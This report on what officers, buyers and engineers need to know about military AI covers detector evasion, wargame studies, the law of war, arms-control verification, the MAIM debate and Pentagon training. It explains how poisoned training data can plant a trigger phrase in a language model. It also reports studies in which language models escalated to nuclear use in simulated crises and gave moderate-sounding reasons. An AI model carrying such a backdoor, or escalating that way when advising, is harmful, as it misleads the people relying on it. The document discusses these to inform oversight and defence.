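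Another remedy is software that monitors the incoming pictures for changes. A drone has little computing power to spare for this, so *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measures both how well such monitors work and how fast they run. A monitor can show that the pictures look different, but not how many of the detector's answers are now wrong, so somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

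### Deceiving the sensor or the training data

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* that if a detector learned from tanks in desert camouflage, the enemy might repaint its tanks in woodland colours. Subtler changes also work. In an experiment they describe, researchers altered the colours in a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice. The model labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence, so a high confidence score does not rule out deception.

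Physical objects can have the same effect. According to *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, the US Army Research Laboratory showed that stickers on vehicles could stop software from recognising the vehicles as military targets.

Russian forces are now trying such tricks in Ukraine. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple reports that they have painted vehicles in bold stripes that could hide them from Ukrainian drones, although AI experts told him that any vivid pattern works only for a short time. One likely reason is that engineers can add pictures of striped lorries to the training data. Russian troops have also set up false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in November 2026. Decoys waste the defenders' time even when people eventually recognise them. In the launcher example,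 a hundred convincing dummies would lower the share of correct alarms from 19 to 14 per cent and add more than three hours of checking.

How well these attacks work in war is uncertain. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says most tests took place in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield, so the risk to fielded systems remains "largely unknown". In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract under a DARPA programme to assess that risk. Until there are results, a commander can at least ask whether testers tried paint, netting and decoys, and how quickly the supplier can retrain the model.

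Tampering with training data corrupts a system before it is used. Starck and colleagues imagine an enemy who knows that foreign analysts are photographing its armoured vehicles and paints a red star on each one. The detector learns that armoured vehicles have red stars. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars from its own vehicles and paints them on civilian cars. The usual test, on pictures held back from training, would not reveal the problem because the armoured vehicles in those pictures have red stars too.

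A very small amount of tampered text can corrupt a language model. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About the same number worked on larger models, although these had trained on far more text. The experiment did not involve targeting, and gibberish is easy to notice, but the result suggests that buyers can't rely on a huge training set to dilute a few bad documents. They should ask where the training data came from, and keep a set of test pictures that the ministry collected separately.

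### Fluent answers that are false

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it further on people's ratings and on practice tasks. When asked a question, the model produces text that is likely to follow it. That text is often true, but a plausible but false name for a regiment may be as likely as the real one. If a test gives no marks for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, training a model to do well on it also rewards guessing.

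A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether its answer is correct. *Act or Escalate?* found that language models misjudge their own accuracy, and that a larger version of a model can err in the opposite direction from a smaller one. An officer who has learned that one version is overconfident can't assume the same of its replacement.

The safest of the staff tasks that Perry lists are those where the answer is easy to check. A planner who asks an AI system to summarize an order can compare the summary with the order itself. If she asks which historical battle resembles her situation, she may need an afternoon in a library to check the answer. A wrong load limit for a bridge looks like a correct one, so somebody has to consult the engineers' report before sending tanks across.

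### Language models in simulated crises

A language model might also give dangerous advice without stating anything false. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames in which five models, now long out of date, played countries. All five escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they picked from a list of actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. No model ever picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in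 all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The study put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model selected nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were more common, and 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, were either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

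The design of the exercise may explain much of the contrast. Payne's models played an opponent over many turns in a game with a winner, while the benchmark asked for one decision at a time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, saw something similar in their own wargame. Their AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Other analysts attribute AI escalation to the many texts about coercion and deterrence in the training data. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell from their few runs which explanation is right.

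Officers should learn how easily language models' answers change, not simply that the models escalate. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine.

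Old findings about how models treat particular countries can mislead. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test by the same group, found that seven older models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The 2026 test used different questions and newer models, and found no such divide.

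Users have some control over how much a language model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reduced one small model's average escalation score by 48 per cent by lowering the setting that controls how random its answers are. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 per cent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or planning without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the particular use is safe.

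Elbaum and Panter's result is useful but doesn't justify their conclusion. Their game did not score whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have looked excellent. The 2026 benchmark can't show whether the models threaten too often, because a threat is the right move in some crises and the benchmark has no answers from human experts to the same questions.

An officer shouldn't judge a recommendation by how moderate its reasons sound. Solopova and colleagues found that the models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited". Staff who use a language model to generate options should ask the same question several times and vary the stated goal. If the answers range from proposing talks to threatening nuclear use, any single answer is of very little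 use as advice.

### What each role needs to know

The operator needs narrow but detailed knowledge of her own system, including how often its alarms are wrong in current conditions. Hay wants units to practise working without AI, as they already practise with map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. He also cites a NASA experiment in which flight crews with automated checklists talked less before acting. Operators should therefore learn to discuss an alarm with a colleague.

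The commander decides whether to treat an alarm as a reason to send another drone or as support for a strike, and she sets how many people check the alarms and for how long. She needs the arithmetic of the launcher example and a list of the conditions the testers left out. She has much less need to know how training adjusts the numbers inside the model.

Buyers need more technical knowledge than commanders, because their contract determines what everyone else can find out. They should insist on the right to run their own tests, separate results for each kind of terrain and weather, and a realistic share of targets in the test data. For language models, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options, varying the country and counting refusals. They also warn that a model given an army's own documents and instructions may behave differently from the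 version they tested, so a published score can't replace a test of the finished product.

Negotiators mainly need to know what another state could check about an AI system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verification for AI with verification under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent measurement. Inspectors could run an agreed set of test pictures through a detector, but the Ukrainian videos show that a good result on some pictures may reveal little about results on others. The owner could also install different software the next day. A negotiator who knows this will be wary of a clause that requires a system to be "reliable" without specifying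 who tests it and on what.

A legislator can know less about models, but has to know which figures to demand. A law that requires 95 per cent accuracy achieves very little, since a detector that never raises an alarm would pass when targets are rare. The effect of requiring a person to approve every target depends on staffing. If a system creates 18 hours of checking per shift, the legislator should ask how many checkers the budget pays for.

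### How much technical depth is enough?

The Pentagon's 2020 education strategy also divided people by role, but how much each role needs to know is disputed. Perry proposes that commanders judge a language model much as they would a junior lieutenant, by its character, its competence and how far people can control it. Officers already know how to assess lieutenants, but models are less consistent. A lieutenant who reads maps well in May will probably still do so in June, while a supplier can replace a model overnight. A model may also give opposite answers to the same question five minutes apart, which lieutenants rarely do. Perry uses published test scores too, but an officer who remembers only the comparison will overestimate how well a model's good work last month predicts its performance now.

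Hay looks mainly to leadership, and wants officers to think critically and question the machine in front of their subordinates. That is sensible, but an officer who doesn't know a detector's error rates doesn't know when to stop questioning it, and may overrule it in terrain where it is more accurate than she is.

Others call for more technical expertise. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* notes that AI literacy often stops at a basic level and advises armed forces to work with outside experts. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms-control research because they think the field is not ready for these systems. If they are right, a delegation might gain more from bringing a specialist to Geneva than from sending its diplomats on a longer course.

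None of these writers compares the decisions of people taught to different depths, so their disagreement about how much to teach rests on experience and analogy. How much each role needs to know could reasonably depend on whether the person can consult a specialist before deciding. A buyer has months and can call one, so he mainly needs to recognise an evasive answer. An operator with two minutes and nobody to call has to know the weaknesses of her own system by heart, but not those of other systems.

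## What do AI specialists need to know about international relations and the law of war?

An engineer who writes software for an army makes legal and diplomatic choices, often without noticing. A badly chosen default label can lead a crew to break the law, and a missing log file can leave a government unable to explain an accident to a rival. AI specialists need to know three rules from the law of war and a few ideas from international relations to recognise such choices.

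### Three rules for every attack

The First Additional Protocol of 1977 sets out the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The United States never joined the protocol, but it accepts the core of all three rules as binding.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at the military targets. If they doubt whether a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, is a military target, Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that it is civilian. A detector that labels every vehicle either "hostile" or "civilian" hides this kind of doubt from the officer. The engineer can add the label "unknown" and make it the default. The army and its lawyers have to decide what confidence score the software must reach before it replaces that label, because the law sets no percentage.

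Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed number of acceptable deaths, so an engineer can't implement the rule by having software approve every attack expected to kill fewer than five civilians. An attack expected to kill five might be lawful if the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, but unlawful if the target is an empty army lorry. The software can estimate the harm and show how uncertain the estimate is, but the commander has to weigh that harm against the military advantage.

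The principle of precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. Engineers can make it harder for an officer to check a target by leaving the date of the latest image off the screen, and if they build a drone without an abort command, the officer can't cancel the attack after launch.

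Engineers usually judge a model by its average error, but the law applies to each attack. Over a whole campaign, a detector might wrongly flag fewer civilian vehicles than tired analysts do. A commander who knows it fails over snow would probably still break the rule on precautions if she struck a vehicle it had flagged there when she could have checked the target first.

### How a rival sees the software

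A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. They may arm in response, and all of them can end up worse off even though none wanted to attack. Scholars call this the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

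An engineer's design choices affect whether other states can tell that a weapon is only for defence. Suppose a company builds drones that shoot down other drones. A software limit can keep them inside the owner's borders, but a neighbour can't see the limit, and an update could remove it overnight. A small battery also limits their range, and the neighbour can estimate its size from a photograph. Even then, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two rivals may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

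Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or do them more harm than good. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's decision as a formula. Let V be the value of victory to the attacker, π the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so a strike is worthwhile only if V is larger than (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

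Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π, the chance of destroying every missile, is 10 per cent, victory must be worth more than 910 to justify a strike. If π is 50 per cent, victory must be worth more than 102. An engineer who adapts the targeting aid to find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers raises π. She may think she is improving reconnaissance, but the rival will see a greater danger of losing its deterrent.

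Scholars disagree about how far AI could raise the chance that a disarming first strike succeeds. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects defenders to respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering weapons. An attacker also can't rehearse such a strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable may still fire early in a crisis.

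Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or extent, and a false alarm can cause it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not trust the system and declared a false alarm. Its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could leave room for that kind of disobedience. For an engineer, the question is whether the software should hold fire or shoot if an officer has 30 seconds to approve a response and doesn't answer. Shooting by default protects the base if the officer is dead, but it would also have launched an attack while Petrov hesitated.

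Governments also communicate through what their forces do, which scholars call signalling. A government might pull its patrol boats back from a disputed island to show that it wants to talk. If route-planning software then detects a gap and sends drones to fill it, the rival receives the opposite message. An engineer can prevent this by adding a setting that lets officials freeze all movements in an area, but only if somebody has told her that governments sometimes leave an area empty on purpose.

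Fujimoto and Benz note that governments normally clear up misunderstandings with evidence, and warn that trust suffers if nobody can explain why an AI system fired. An engineer can keep logs of what the sensors detected and which version of the software was running, in a form that the government could show to a rival after an accident without revealing the system's weaknesses. An agreement to exchange such logs would be a confidence-building measure.

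### Two states and a fast response system

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to field a system that responds to an incoming attack within seconds, without waiting for a person. Each state scores the four possible outcomes, with higher numbers for better results. The two columns of scores represent different views of the system's value.

| What happens | Score if mutual restraint is best | Score if fielding alone is best |
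|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 4 | 3 |
| This state fields, the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both states field | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back, the rival fields | 1 | 1 |

When mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, a state's best choice depends on p, the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back has an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and fielding the system has an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half. A state that puts p at 0.4 will field the system, because 2.4 is more than 2.2, even though both states would prefer a world without it. If inspections raise its estimate to 0.7, holding back is better, at 3.1 against 2.7. Verification can therefore change the outcome even when both states' preferences stay the same.

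If a state's best outcome is to be the only one fielding the system, holding back is worth 1 + 2p and fielding is worth 2 + 2p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. Fielding is therefore better by one point whatever the rival does. If inspectors proved that the rival had no such system, they would only confirm that the state could safely gain an advantage by fielding its own.

Verification would then need to be backed by a penalty for cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability d, and its rival fields its own system before the cheating state has gained anything. Cheating then yields an average of 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d, points, which is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint if d is above one half. Negotiators in this situation have to agree on how quickly a wronged state may respond, as well as what inspectors may look at.

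In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Researchers disagree about which game describes military AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the race towards superintelligence as a trust dilemma because racing makes both war and loss of control more likely. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such games, presents limits on lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. The model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state, whose best outcome is to press ahead while the rival accepts limits. In the published example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

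AI specialists can help settle part of this dispute by testing how often a fast system fires at flocks of birds. Such an error could start a war by accident, which would make being the only side to field the system less attractive than the minister assumes. But tests can't determine how much a government values an advantage over its rival, and a government that values it highly enough may accept that risk.

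### Counting warheads through a canister

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that arms control reduced the danger from nuclear weapons by limiting whatever made each side fear a first strike. It worked partly because scientists gave inspectors something to measure. Nobody has done the same for military AI, and diplomats can't do it without people who understand the systems, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead the work.

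The neutron measurements they present as a model come from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres, and it planned to convert some SS-20 bases to house the SS-25. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

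The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, which pass through the canister wall. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections, a team of at most ten people took readings outside each canister. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the inspectors accepted the missile as an SS-25. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever its reading.

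This procedure worked because the warheads, which distinguished the banned missile, emit neutrons. Both sides had agreed on the benchmark and recorded the data together. The measurement also showed how many warheads were inside while revealing little about their design. Sandia Lab News reports that negotiators later approved the same equipment for two more treaties, under which inspectors used it to confirm declarations that objects were non-nuclear.

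Physical measurements can't distinguish a program that waits for a person's approval from one that doesn't, and the difference may be one line of code. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does by studying its internal parts, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet produce evidence all experts would accept. If inspectors read the code and training data instead, they would learn the system's weaknesses, which its owner has good reason to hide.

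Engineers have a partial substitute. They can calculate a file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character in the file. Inspectors could choose drones at random, as they once chose canisters, and compare the fingerprint of each drone's software with the one on record. If they could trust the device that read the file, a match would show that the drone carried the declared software that day. It wouldn't show how the software behaves over snow. Nor would it stop the owner from loading another version after the inspectors had left, which takes much less time than putting two more warheads on a missile.

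Fujimoto and Benz suggest measuring computing power instead, because inspectors can count chips. They propose research into whether danger rises with computing power more clearly in military AI than in AI generally. A limit on chips might restrict a large planning system but not the targeting aid, because a detector small enough to run on a drone needs little computing power. Fujimoto and Benz also propose agreeing which parts of a system inspectors may see, and building safeguards that an owner can't easily remove.

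### Missiles, germs and software

The two researchers chose nuclear weapons as their model because the stakes are comparable, enemies have a long record of agreements on them, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Drawing on earlier work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they also list differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons also require large physical plants. AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

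Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more damaging objection in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learned little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one with access to an AI model might learn how the army plans, which data it has and what the country's companies know.

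Instead, they want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. That would give engineers a clear task. But a mark identifies only the systems whose owners chose to apply it, and a state would not mark the systems its rivals fear most.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, may be a better guide to these problems than the missile treaty. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned of its scale from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. Members had agreed in 1987 to send each other annual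 reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks. Such a confidence-building measure depends on honest reporting, so it could not expose a state determined to lie.

Experts began to study possible checks on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, but the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001. Its ambassador said the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also worried about exposing companies' secrets. Both objections would apply to AI. A data centre that serves a bank can also train a targeting model, just as a vaccine laboratory can make weapons. Fujimoto and Benz recognise the parallel and expect AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

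Dual use alone does not make verification impossible, however. Factories use many of the chemicals that go into chemical weapons, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013. Russia shielded Syria with vetoes in the UN Security Council. In August 2022, Russia also halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, although the measuring equipment worked. The treaty expired in February 2026.

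The chemical and nuclear cases suggest that even a good instrument would depend on states that want to keep the agreement, or that others can punish for breaking it. An AI specialist who knew only the neutron story might miss this and conclude that arms control needs only a clever instrument.

### The debate on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Their proposal concerns superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect a state that builds it alone either to dominate its rivals or to lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they expect the rivals to sabotage the project first, by corrupting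 its training, hacking its data centres or bombing them. If every state expects this, none should rush to build superintelligence.

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAD, each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither had a reason to strike first. MAIM instead threatens a strike before the rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, who works at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories for a moment of danger that nobody can define.

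Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics are judging MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) by the wrong standard. The prospect of losing the project is the deterrent, so MAIM doesn't require retaliation or require the victim to know who carried out the sabotage. They also say that fear, poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least add agreed steps of escalation, talks about limits and, eventually, inspections.

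*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why deterrence might need a new form in the AI race. In its model, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. The size of the possible disaster therefore does not affect the decision, whereas in the nuclear formula a larger disaster always makes a first strike less attractive. If states could reliably sabotage each other's projects, they would have another reason to hold back, since a project that rivals will wreck is a poor investment.

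One central dispute is whether sabotage would be reliable. Mazarr and colleagues think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced work needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects become able to withstand hacking, the threat of sabotage would depend on missiles alone, which would be very unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

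Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to observe each other's AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit.

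Rendall and colleagues' answer on attribution is convincing, but their answer on red lines is weaker. They see early signs of AI speeding up its own development in the work that coding agents already do. If AI takes over research task by task, it will reach "full autonomy" gradually, and the last step may be a manager's decision to stop checking results. Satellite images can show a data centre but not that decision. A rival might therefore not notice that this red line had been crossed, whereas even a vague threat of nuclear retaliation concerns an attack that the victim would notice.

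The general dangers of a race don't justify MAIM either. A state that adopts sabotage as doctrine will prepare teams and plans for it, which probably makes an attack based on false information more likely. MAIM's defenders would have to show that the agreed steps and inspections reduce the risk by more than these preparations increase it. So far, people on both sides of the debate have offered arguments on this point but no evidence.

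The dispute matters to engineers who design data centres. Under MAIM, states should avoid protecting them in ways that a rival could see as preparation for a dash. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends that states promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse, conceal and harden their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for AI infrastructure that can survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Thick walls and backup sites could therefore calm or alarm a rival, depending on which theory its government believes.

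Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons challenges the premise of MAIM. If superintelligence can't disarm a nuclear power, a state that falls behind has much less reason to risk war by sabotaging the leader. Assessing whether it can requires knowing how submarines and mobile launchers are hidden and what an AI system could infer from sensor data. The exchange over MAIM suggests that AI researchers should help lead such work, as Fujimoto and Benz propose, but not lead it alone. Security scholars didn't ask what would trigger an attack and who could observe it until the proposal was public, and they needed AI specialists to answer those questions.

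## How have armed forces taught their officers about AI?

The United States has published far more than any other country about teaching AI to its forces. In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for educating service members about AI, and listed nine subjects for a basic curriculum. They included software coding, how neural networks reach decisions and AI's effect on military doctrine. They also included the technology's biases and weaknesses, which an officer needs to understand to judge a system somebody else built.

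### Six roles in the 2020 strategy

The Department of Defense (2020) issued an AI Education Strategy. In it, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, called for "targeted upskilling across the entire DoD workforce" and divided that workforce into six roles.

| Role | People in it | What they mainly have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals, admirals and senior civilians who set policy | What AI can do, what the risks are and where to invest |
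| Drive AI | Managers who buy and deliver systems | How to run an AI project and get it to the forces |
| Create AI | Engineers and data scientists | Advanced machine learning and software |
| Embed AI | Specialists who install and adapt systems in units | Handling data and fixing faults |
| Facilitate AI | Product managers and designers | Turning users' needs into instructions for engineers |
| Employ AI | Everyone who uses the finished tools | Basic concepts, and how to use a tool and read its output |

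In the example of the targeting aid, the officer on the night shift falls under Employ AI, the general who releases the aid under Lead AI and the procurement official under Drive AI. The military lawyer who reviews the aid has no role of her own. She neither uses it nor commands anyone who does, but she needs to know more about how it fails than most of its users.

The Pentagon carried out parts of this plan. By 2023 it was trying out a "Lead AI" course for senior leaders, but the Embed AI role appeared to have no training attached (Cruickshank, *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, 2023). In 2022 the Pentagon closed the office that had written the strategy and gave its work to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which it moved down the hierarchy in August 2025. In November 2026 it renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office" but left its mission unchanged (Military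 AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

A bigger obstacle to training people by role was that the Pentagon didn't know who was in which role. CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* suggested that personnel offices record each post's AI role by reusing a two-digit function code that every post in the department already had, but that was outdated and little used.

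GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon still could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that required AI skills. Officials had defined work roles but had not assigned anyone to enter them in the personnel databases or set a deadline. In August 2024 the Pentagon replied that it would code the roles by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. A year later it had given GAO no further update. Until the roles are coded, the Pentagon can count how many people finished a course but not what share of those who need the course have finished it.

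### Training modelled on battlefield medicine

Cruickshank, a researcher at the US Military Academy at West Point, thought the debate about military AI talent paid too much attention to experts. In the journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, he proposed "skills in depth", a scheme with five layers in which the more technical layers have far fewer people.

At the bottom level are the users, since most service members will meet AI as one component of a vehicle or command system that a contractor built. They need to know roughly how machine learning works and, above all, be able to notice when their own equipment is malfunctioning. Cruickshank points out that a map application fails for different reasons than a detection model in a camera, so he would teach users during the training that Army units already receive with new equipment.

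Leaders and buyers form the next layer. They learn which problems suit AI and how to evaluate an offer, but they do no technical work. Technicians adjust models to new conditions, test them on new data and check that the data is sound. These tasks could take as much time as a second job. "Functionaries" have graduate training and build quick solutions for a particular headquarters. The experts work only on AI.

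A division with 10,000 users might have 100 technicians, ten functionaries and one expert. These figures are invented, but Cruickshank expects numbers to fall roughly like this because each level costs much more to teach than the one below and units need the higher skills less often. He also worries that experts in uniform would lose their skills through lack of practice. The Army Reserve might suit them better because they could keep working in industry. The Army has since commissioned several technology executives as reserve officers.

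His model is military medicine, in which every soldier learns first aid, medics serve with units, more highly trained staff work at an aid station, and surgeons work at a hospital in the rear. The comparison is useful for deciding how many people to train, but less useful for deciding how technicians will find out that something is wrong. A soldier can see that a comrade is bleeding, but a user whose detector misses launchers sees only an empty screen, so technicians can't wait for users to report a fault.

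Technicians who adjust models in the field create another difficulty, because an adjusted model differs from the one that testers measured and a lawyer reviewed. For example, a technician who retrains a targeting aid on last week's footage may make it more accurate over snow but less accurate over farmland. The technician's course therefore has to cover how to test a model after every change and when to send it back to its developer.

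Cruickshank would educate leaders and buyers first, then users and technicians as equipment arrives. GAO's study of AI purchases only partly supports this order, because the buyers lacked access to data scientists and engineers, whom Cruickshank would train last. A short course might help a buyer recognise a doubtful accuracy figure, but the buyer would still need an expert to consult about it.

### The American courses

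American officers can now study AI for anything from a few hours to a couple of years. These courses and programmes show the range.

| Course | Students | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army AI scholars | Lieutenants and captains | Master's degree, then a tour at the Army's AI centre | An AI-related field, followed by practical work |
| Army AI cloud technicians | Soldiers who will maintain systems | Classroom course, then a tour | Python programming, cloud computing and basic changes to models |
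| Intelligence warrant officers | Army technical specialists in mid-career | Part of their advanced course | How machine learning works, how it fails and where they will meet it |
| MIT pilot for the Air Force and Space Force | 230 leaders, developers and users | Several courses over an 18-month pilot | A separate curriculum for each of the three groups |
| Naval Postgraduate School certificate | Officers and defence civilians | Part-time distance learning | Applied AI for military use |

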